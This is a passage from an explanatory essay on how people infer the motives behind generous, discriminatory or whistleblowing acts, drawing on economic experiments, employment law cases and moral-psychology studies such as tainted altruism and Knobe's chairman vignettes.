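| Receiver would learn of the game (first study) | 40 | 11 (28%) |
| Receiver would learn of the game (second study) | 21 | 9 (43%) |
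| Receiver would never learn of the game | 24 | 1 (4%) |

Of the 43 dictators in the first two groups who had planned to give something, 17 took the $9 instead. In the private version, where the receiver was going to remain ignorant, almost nobody left. This rules out several other explanations, because they would apply equally in the private version. For example, dictators might have felt that leaving relieved them of responsibility, disliked having to choose, or thought the researchers wanted them to leave.

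Dana and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A dictator who has *X* dollars and gives *m* of them has satisfaction

*U* = *X* − *m* − *α*|*μ* − *m*|

where *μ* is the amount she thinks the receiver expects and *α* measures how much she minds departing from it. Suppose she has $10, thinks the receiver expects $5, and has an *α* of 2. Keeping everything is worth 10 − (2 × 5), or 0, to her. Giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who knows nothing expects nothing. So she would give away half her money if she had to stay, and would look as generous as anyone in the room, but she would much rather not be there. Dana and colleagues compare her to someone who gives to beggars but crosses the street to avoid them.

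People also do this outside the laboratory. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, a 2024 paper on giving, mentions field experiments in which people went to some trouble to avoid being asked for money, such as using a less convenient exit. If the hospital donor gives whenever the fundraiser reaches her but has told her secretary never to put his calls through, her gifts are poor evidence that she cares about the children.

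Leaving doesn't prove selfishness, though. A dictator who plans to keep most of the money may leave to spare the receiver the disappointment of finding out, which shows some concern for the receiver's feelings. Keeping the money doesn't prove indifference either, since some participants said in interviews afterwards that they believed people should keep all $10 and that others expected this. Many dictators also passed the test. In the two ordinary games, 26 of 61 stayed and gave something, and in the private game, 13 of 24 gave money to someone who would never know it was a gift. Dana and colleagues accept that some people care about others, and claim only that researchers can't infer this from a gift alone.

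Adding an option can also show that a generous choice was an attempt to avoid doing something worse. In *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations*, Capraro (2018) told online participants that they must either steal another person's $0.30 fee or donate their own, and 28 per cent donated. When a second group could also leave without doing either, 70 per cent left and only 3 per cent donated. Most donors in the first group apparently cared more about not stealing than about enriching a stranger, and several participants explained that they were not thieves. When leaving cost $0.05, only 30 per cent left and most of the others stole, so many people valued not stealing at less than five cents. These choices did not affect anyone's pay, although Capraro had told participants that they would. In a later study with real money and the milder word "take", 21 per cent still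 gave their money away when they could not leave.

### Asking what it will cost

People also judge motives by how someone reaches a decision. If you ask a friend to drive you to a shop and she first asks how far it is, you may suspect she is looking for an excuse. Theorists have predicted that people will distrust anyone who checks how burdensome helping would be before agreeing to help.

Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, tested this with 1,088 people online. Decision-makers chose between a fair option, which gave them and a stranger 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which gave them 30 cents and the stranger 10. Some saw the amounts at the start. Others knew only that one option was fair and the other favoured them, and could choose whether to see the amounts. Observers earned a bonus for correctly guessing what a decision-maker had done.

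Observers guessed well except about people who had chosen to look at the amounts. They overestimated how often these people would be selfish by 23 percentage points. Those who looked were no more selfish than those who had seen the amounts from the start. Only about 10 per cent of people declined to look, which may partly explain the mistake. If nearly everyone looks, looking has a likelihood ratio close to 1, just like claiming to be altruistic at the opening of a children's ward. Capraro and Kuilder suggest another explanation, that people who looked felt slightly guilty and made up for it by being fair.

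In a second experiment, 213 people reported how much they usually try to find out the consequences before doing something like lending a friend money. They then divided ten cents with a stranger. The people who said they looked more gave less, as observers generally expected. The self-report therefore predicted behaviour, although the act of looking had not. But it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in giving, too little to judge any particular person by. About a quarter of observers expected *more* generosity from people who looked, perhaps because a careful person may also be a considerate one.

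### Estimating motives from many choices

A single choice is usually compatible with several motives. Suppose someone chooses $4 each for herself and a stranger over $5 for herself and $1 for the stranger. She may want the stranger to have more money, or she may just dislike having more than the stranger. These motives are hard to separate in the ordinary dictator game because, up to an equal split, every dollar she gives also narrows the gap.

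Varying the payoffs solves this problem. Suppose she can now choose between $3 each and $3 for herself with $5 for the stranger. Someone who wants the stranger to do well will choose the unequal split, and someone who hates being behind will choose the equal one. Someone who dislikes only being ahead has no reason to prefer either.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, built a model on this idea. Participants made repeated choices between two options, each of which gave both players between 1 and 5 units, and the researchers drew the amounts at random. If an option gives the chooser *x* and the other player *y*, one version of the model values it at

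*U* = *Vx*^*γ* + *Wy*^*γ* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0)^*γ* − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0)^*γ*

*V* is the weight the chooser puts on her own payoff, and *W* is the weight she puts on the other player's. *α* measures how much she dislikes being behind, which the researchers call envy, and *β* measures how much she dislikes being ahead, which they call guilt. The exponent *γ* allows large amounts to count for more or less than their size. In the model, she usually, but not always, chooses the option with the higher value.

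In the model, an observer starts with a range of guesses about these weights. After each choice, the observer multiplies the probability of each guess by how likely the choice would be if that guess were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The donor's listener used the same rule, but with two possible motives instead of many. The estimates change a little after one choice and become much more precise after many.

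Stanley and colleagues compared 526 versions of the equation and settled on one with seven parameters. Most people put a reliably positive weight on the stranger's payoff, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind, which is the opposite of what economists usually assume and what other participants expected. The model predicted participants' guesses about one another better than rival models that sorted people into types such as "selfish" or "fair". This suggests that people ordinarily think of motives as a matter of degree. It may therefore be better to ask how much weight the hospital donor gave the children than whether she was an altruist.

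Even a perfect estimate of *W* would not show why someone gives weight to a stranger's payoff. Stanley and colleagues set aside reputation, self-image and social norms, and designed the games to give people little chance to act for strategic reasons. Someone who wants strangers to do well for their own sake could have the same *W* as someone who enjoys thinking of herself as generous. Researchers can sometimes distinguish the two with the paid exit in Dana's experiment, because it changes who will know about a choice as well as who gets the money.

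### Testing an employer's reasons

Judges and juries often have to decide what moved someone on the evidence of a single decision. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex or religion, among other things, but employers rarely admit to discriminating. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court therefore set out a way to test an employer's explanation using indirect evidence. LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) summarises its three steps:

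1. The employee presents a basic case of discrimination, known as a prima facie case.
2. The employer offers a legitimate reason for the decision.
3. The employee shows that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Percy Green was a black mechanic whom the company had laid off. He then joined a protest in which activists used their cars to block the roads to its plant. When he applied for a job again, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court accepted this as a legitimate reason but said that Green must have a chance to show that it was not the real one, for instance by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. This test is sound because it compares people who behaved alike but differed in race. If the company really objected to the conduct, it should have treated them the same.

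The second step is easy for employers, who only have to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, not prove that they acted on it. The stated reason doesn't settle the case, but it gives the employee something specific to disprove, perhaps by showing that the employer broke its own rules or changed its story.

Proving that the employer lied may not be enough either. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing a black supervisor, but thought his boss might have disliked him personally. The Supreme Court held that the judge did not have to find discrimination. In 2000 it added that a jury may infer discrimination from a basic case and a false explanation, without further proof. This position is reasonable because employers who discriminate often give false reasons, but so do employers who want to hide a grudge or a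 favour to a friend. A lie makes discrimination more likely, but how much more depends on how plausible these other explanations are.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the test in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job that went to a lesbian woman. The department then demoted her and hired a gay man to do her old job. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* explains that the lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer discriminated against the majority. In effect, they treated such claims as less likely to be true from the outset. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement, so the first step of the test is now the same for employees from majority and minority groups. It did not decide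 whether the department had discriminated against Ames.

Some judges want to abandon the test. In *Hittle v. City of Stockton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about it. He pointed out that the Court had designed the test for trials before a judge, whereas courts now mostly use it to decide whether a case should go to trial. At that stage, an employee needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find discrimination, but the test's third step, read literally, requires the employee to prove that the employer's reason was a pretext. Thomas is right that this is too much to require before trial, and a court that read the step literally could dismiss the case of an employee whose evidence would have persuaded a jury.

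The Supreme Court has nevertheless left the three-step test in place. It turned down another challenge in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). It also declined to revisit the test in the case of a dismissed career counsellor, as Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports. Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the test. Some let an employee go to trial without following the steps if the evidence as a whole forms a "convincing mosaic" of discrimination.

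### Whistleblowers with a grudge

American discrimination law requires investigating motives because the motive is part of the wrong. British lawmakers faced a different question about whistleblowers, who may expose real wrongdoing for bad reasons. For example, a nurse who reports a hospital's faulty ventilators because she hates the manager who bought them still makes her patients safer.

Before 2013, whistleblowers could lose their legal protection because of their motives. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protected most disclosures only if the worker made them "in good faith", and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal held that good faith required more than honesty. Mrs Street had accused her manager of fraud and other misconduct. The employment tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed her allegations and was not seeking personal gain, but she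 lost because it found that she had acted out of personal antagonism. The decision gave employers a reason to search for a whistleblower's grudges instead of answering the allegations.

Parliament changed this in section 18 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, which removed good faith as a condition of protection. If a tribunal finds that a worker made a protected disclosure in bad faith, it may now reduce her compensation by up to 25 per cent, where it considers this just and equitable. If the nurse's employer dismissed her for reporting the ventilators, and the tribunal would otherwise have awarded her £40,000, her hatred of the manager could reduce the award by at most £10,000, but it could not make her lose the case.

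Section 17 of the same Act added a different condition, that the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. This condition concerns the worker's belief about the disclosure, not the motive for making it. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), an estate agent had complained that his firm was manipulating its accounts to reduce the commission of about a hundred managers, including him, though he was mainly worried about his own pay. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, holding that a worker's belief in the public interest need not be the predominant motive for the disclosure.

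Motive still matters to protection in some cases. A worker who goes to the press, for example, normally loses protection if she acts for personal gain. This exception is easier to apply than the old rule, because a tribunal can look for a payment, whereas it has to infer antagonism from a history of quarrels. Tribunals still have to make that kind of inference when they apply the reduction for bad faith, but a mistake now does less damage.

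Tribunals must also decide why the employer acted, and even a sincere answer may mislead them. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), an employee reported suspected breaches of company rules, and her line manager responded by building a false case that her work was poor. Another manager believed him and dismissed her for poor performance. The second manager could truthfully have said that she had no wish to punish a whistleblower. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held that the real reason for the dismissal was the employee's report, because her line manager had hidden it behind an invented reason.

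## How do people judge acts done from mixed or admitted motives?

Suppose the hospital donor admits that she paid for the ward to get good publicity for her business. Mill and Ross would say that her gift was still permissible, and most philosophers would give her little credit for it. Ordinary observers can be harsher. Newman and Cain (2014) found in *Tainted Altruism* that people may think worse of someone who does good for a selfish reason than of someone who is equally selfish and does no good.

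*The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports preregistered replications of two earlier experiments, with 501 American participants. Some read that Frank Mulberry, who owned a chain of department stores, gave several million dollars to a children's hospital because he knew the publicity would bring more people to his stores. Others read that he spent several million on advertising for the same reason. Participants rated how ethical he was, how much they approved of his behaviour and how much they liked him, each from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

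Two more groups read the same stories with a reminder at the end. Those who read that Mulberry gave to the hospital were reminded that he could have bought advertising instead, and none of the money would have gone to charity. Those who read that he bought advertising were reminded that he could have given the money to charity and still improved his company's reputation.

| | Overall rating | How deceptive he seemed |
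|---|---:|---:|
| Gave to the hospital | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Bought advertising | 6.76 | 3.36 |
| Gave to the hospital, with reminder | 6.56 | 4.34 |
| Bought advertising, with reminder | 5.58 | – |

Participants clearly preferred the man who bought advertising when they did not get the reminder, but preferred the man who gave to the hospital when they did. In Newman and Cain's original experiment, the difference without the reminder was smaller (5.70 against 6.34) and of borderline statistical significance, so the replication is better evidence.

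The same participants then imagined hiring a fundraiser, some for a charity and others for a corporation. One candidate, Daniel P., ran a profit-making firm that charged more than its rival but could raise more money. In one of the original choices, a charity would earn $1.1 million if it hired Daniel, who would make $55,000, or $1 million if it hired his rival, who would make $10,000. People choosing for a charity gave up more money to avoid Daniel than people choosing for a corporation did. They also thought him less moral (5.16 against 5.74) but rated his work as equally beneficial. Alcala and colleagues had excluded 149 people who failed a comprehension check or chose inconsistently, but the difference in the moral ratings remained when they included everyone.

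### Is this a mistake?

The best argument that it is a mistake to judge the charitable Mulberry more harshly is that both Mulberrys have the same motive and spend similar sums, but he also helps sick children. It is hard to see how that could make him worse. Participants also learn nothing new about him from being reminded that he could have bought advertising, since anyone could have worked that out. If the reminder reverses their judgments, they probably hadn't thought the matter through.

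Newman and Cain think that observers compare someone who does good for a selfish reason with a person who does the same thing selflessly, which makes him look bad. They think it doesn't occur to observers that someone who merely buys advertising could have been more generous. In another of their experiments, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants who read only one version of the story thought him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop (4.75 against 5.62). Those who read both versions rated him about the same in each.

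The effect can occur even when no one uses charity as a means to profit. Newman and Cain also asked about the clothing company Gap, which had pledged half the profits from certain products to fighting disease. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain* reports that people rated Gap poorly when reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly when they also considered that it could have given nothing.

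Such judgments can cost charities money. Newman and Cain describe Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When people learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, they criticized him fiercely, and his company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

A defender of the harsher judgment can point out that participants were rating Mulberry, not only the results of his gift. Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, asked people in Sweden and the United States about various helpers, including a man who volunteers at a soup kitchen. Making the amount of help about five times larger hardly changed people's impressions, but they thought less of helpers with mixed motives. This explains why the benefit to the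 hospital raised Mulberry's rating so little, but not why he was rated lower than the advertiser, who had the same motive.

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people reward helpers with praise, trust and status partly because they expect them to help again, even when it requires sacrifice. Someone who helps only for publicity may receive these rewards without being willing to do that. A shopper who sees Mulberry's name on a hospital wall might trust him more than she should, whereas an advertisement for his stores would not mislead her. On this view, people think less of him because he seems to be claiming credit he hasn't earned.

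If that is right, admitting a selfish motive should remove the penalty. Hafenbrädl tested this with the story of the volunteer, here called Andy. In the usual version, participants rated Andy's morality 4.63 if he worked at the shelter and 5.33 if he worked at the coffee shop. When he told the woman at his interview that he was only there to date her, the ratings were 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09 for the coffee shop. The difference disappeared, though partly because the coffee shop rating fell.

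In another experiment, with 1,195 participants, the owner of a drug company expects to make $7 million from a new drug and also plans to give it away in poor countries. Participants rated her 6.32 if she told investors about the free drugs but not the profit, and 7.99 if she told them about both. An owner who planned only to make the profit got 7.45. So the charitable plan raised her rating above the purely selfish owner's only when she disclosed the profit.

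Hafenbrädl also found that people judge some selfish motives more harshly than others. Participants thought worse of someone who helped to win praise, liking, trust or status than of someone who did something morally neutral, such as buying novels. But they did not think worse of someone who helped to feel good or to see himself as highly moral. These motives are also self-interested, but the rewards do not come from other people.

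The evidence that people are reacting to a suspected pretence is therefore strong, but it does not fully justify their reaction. Nobody in Mulberry's story hears him claim to be generous. People rate him higher when reminded that he could have bought advertising, although the reminder does not make his gift any less misleading. Daniel's case also fits Hafenbrädl's theory poorly, because the charity that hires him knows he works for profit. It is reasonable to withhold praise from Mulberry and to be cautious about trusting him, but it is not reasonable to conclude that he would have done better to buy advertising.

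### What does an admission achieve?

People's reactions to hypocrites also depend on whether they feel misled. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies by the psychologist Jillian Jordan and her colleagues. Participants who knew nothing about a person's behavior thought better of him if he condemned other people's wrongdoing. Condemning it improved his reputation more than saying he didn't do it himself.

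In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan and her colleagues found that participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and directly denied doing so. Participants were much kinder to "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it, and judged them no more harshly than people who did the same things and said nothing. Admitting to a different, equally serious wrong did not help. The paper concludes that people object to the false impression hypocrites give, and not simply to the gap between their words and their actions.

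Companies can benefit from the same kind of openness. Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, review evidence that people tend to think better of companies that stress the business case for their good works than of those that stress the moral case, because the business case protects them from charges of hypocrisy. People might therefore respond more warmly if the donor's company said that the ward would be good for its reputation than if it spoke of its duty to sick children. Even a company that really does act from duty may look better if it doesn't say so.

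Candour does not always help, however. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, on people who say that lying is sometimes acceptable and behave accordingly. Observers can still judge these people more harshly than they judge hypocrites. One likely reason is that an honest hypocrite still accepts the rule he breaks, whereas someone who defends occasional lying gives listeners a reason to doubt what he says next.

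Someone who admits her motive can also get less credit than she deserves. Raihani and Power report that people see donors with a personal connection to the cause as less charitable. If the hospital donor gave out of gratitude to the doctors who treated her son, saying so might make her seem less generous, even though she wanted nothing for herself.

When a donor admits that she wanted publicity, listeners have good reason to think her both less altruistic and more honest than they otherwise would. But if people regularly reward such admissions, a calculating donor could confess to a harmless selfish motive to hide a worse one.

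### The criminal and the kitten

People also judge a good deed partly by what else they know about the person. In *Moral contamination*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) told participants about Leonard, who sees a burning building and a crying child whose kitten is still inside. He runs in "without thinking and completely on impulse" and saves the kitten. Some participants also read that Leonard had raped and assaulted seven women.

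In a study with 314 participants, those who knew about Leonard's crimes rated his rescue 5.37 out of 7 for moral goodness, compared with 5.92 among those who knew nothing about him. Suspicion of an ulterior motive does not seem to explain the difference, since 84 per cent of those who knew about the crimes said he had no other motive, and the difference remained when the researchers left out everyone who suspected one.

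Participants might also have used the question about the rescue to express their disgust at the man. Protzko and Schooler tested this by letting some participants give their other thoughts about him, and found no evidence for it. They also found that a person's good record did not make a bad act seem less bad.

The difference is modest, and even people who knew the worst about Leonard thought the rescue was good. Still, his crimes did not change what he did for the kitten or, in most participants' view, why he did it. Someone might reasonably say that the rescue does little to redeem his character, but it is harder to argue that the rescue itself was less good.

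### The chairman who didn't care

Moral judgments seem to affect even people's views about what someone did intentionally. The best-known evidence comes from two stories by Joshua Knobe, in which an indifferent company chairman approves a profitable programme after a vice-president tells him how it will affect the environment. The programme harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other.

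In an experiment published in 2003, Knobe gave these stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories he foresees the effect without aiming at it, so a defender of double effect would classify both the harm and the help as side effects.

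One explanation is that people's wish to blame him biases their judgment. They find his indifference outrageous and call the harm intentional to support their condemnation. If so, the asymmetry is an error that jurors, for example, should try to avoid. But in a 2006 study by Liane Young and her colleagues, people with brain damage that dulls their emotional responses showed the same asymmetry. So anger is probably not the whole explanation, though people can also want to blame someone without feeling angry.

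The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that the answers reflect how people talk rather than what they think about the chairman's mind. People avoid saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally because it sounds like an excuse. Fewer people agree when asked whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, which fits this explanation. The experiment may therefore be weaker evidence about how people understand intentions than it first appears.

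Knobe came to think that people use the concept of intentional action correctly, and that moral considerations are part of it. He and Dean Pettit compared the concept with words for temperature. A drink at room temperature is cold for a coffee but warm for a beer, because people expect coffee to be hot and beer to be cold. Similarly, people expect a decent person to be against harming the environment and at least somewhat in favour of helping it. By these standards, the indifferent chairman is more favourable to harming the environment than he should be, and less favourable to helping it.

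Edouard Machery proposed an explanation that does not involve morality. He thinks people regard a downside as intentional when someone knowingly accepts it to get a benefit. In his example, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie and learns that it now costs a dollar more. He says he doesn't care about the dollar and only wants the drink. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although there was nothing wrong with paying it. Critics reply that paying was the man's means of getting the drink, whereas the harm to the environment was a side effect.

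Richard Holton's explanation is that people break a rule intentionally if they know they are breaking it, but follow a rule intentionally only if they let it guide them. When the chairman's programme harms the environment, he knows he is violating a norm against damaging it, but when the programme helps, he isn't guided by any concern for the environment. This explanation also fits a later experiment by Knobe, in which a businessman in Nazi Germany who cares only about profit knowingly breaks a racist law. Most people said he broke it intentionally, though they presumably didn't blame him. That counts against the idea that people call an effect intentional only because they want to condemn someone.

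Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right, and more than one may be. On several of them, a person who says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally has already judged his conduct by some norm. Using that statement as independent proof that he did wrong would then be circular, because it would count the same disapproval twice.

Suppose the hospital donor knew that her ward would take nurses away from sicker patients elsewhere, and said she didn't care. Many people would probably say that she harmed those patients intentionally. If the ward had attracted more nurses to the whole area, and she had been equally indifferent, few would say that she helped the other patients intentionally. To find out what was in her mind, it is better to ask what she foresaw, what she was trying to achieve and whether a different effect on other patients would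 have changed her plans.

### How a whistleblower's choice of audience affects the motive people see

Observers often have to judge a motive that nobody has stated. A German study asked people about Dr Bauer, a hospital doctor who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment that patients never received. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) reproduces these stories and compares language models' answers with those of the human participants, 125 in one version of the study and 742 in another. Participants were most inclined to think that Dr Bauer wanted to harm others when he went to the newspaper, and least inclined to think that he acted from duty when he kept quiet.

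In a related part of the German study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who discovers that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. The participants described his motives in their own words. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned each motive, and an answer could mention several. A language model classified the answers, and its results closely matched those of the original researchers.

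| What Stephan did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept quiet | 2% | 53% | 81% | 9% |
| Told the compliance department | 73% | 49% | 33% | 12% |
| Told the regulator | 74% | 54% | 26% | 9% |
| Told a newspaper | 45% | 35% | 29% | 16% |

People mentioned duty and concern for others much less often when Stephan went to the newspaper than when he went to the regulator. They more often mentioned a wish to harm, but each group had only about 50 people, so this difference amounts to a few answers. The ratings of Dr Bauer are better evidence on that point. People also attributed some caring motives to Stephan when he kept quiet, perhaps because they thought he was protecting his colleagues.

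Who Dr Bauer told also affected people's opinion of his character. In the larger sample, they rated it 4.07 out of 6 when he told the compliance department and 3.87 when he told the authorities, but only 2.83 when he told the newspaper, barely above the 2.64 he got for keeping quiet.

The researchers varied only what Dr Bauer did with the information, so these ratings don't show whether people thought badly of him because they suspected his motives. People could equally have disapproved of his going to the press and then supposed that he had a bad motive. One statement they used to measure duty was that he "wanted to do the right thing", and anyone who thought he had done wrong would be less likely to agree with it. Knobe's chairman case is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

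Going to a newspaper can be evidence of spite, but only if spiteful whistleblowers do it more often than others. The stories leave out whether Dr Bauer had first complained inside the hospital. If he had, and the managers had ignored him, a doctor who only wanted to stop the fraud would have had good reason to call a journalist. A British tribunal deciding whether to reduce a whistleblower's compensation for bad faith should therefore not treat her call to the press as a sign of malice until it has found out what else she had tried.
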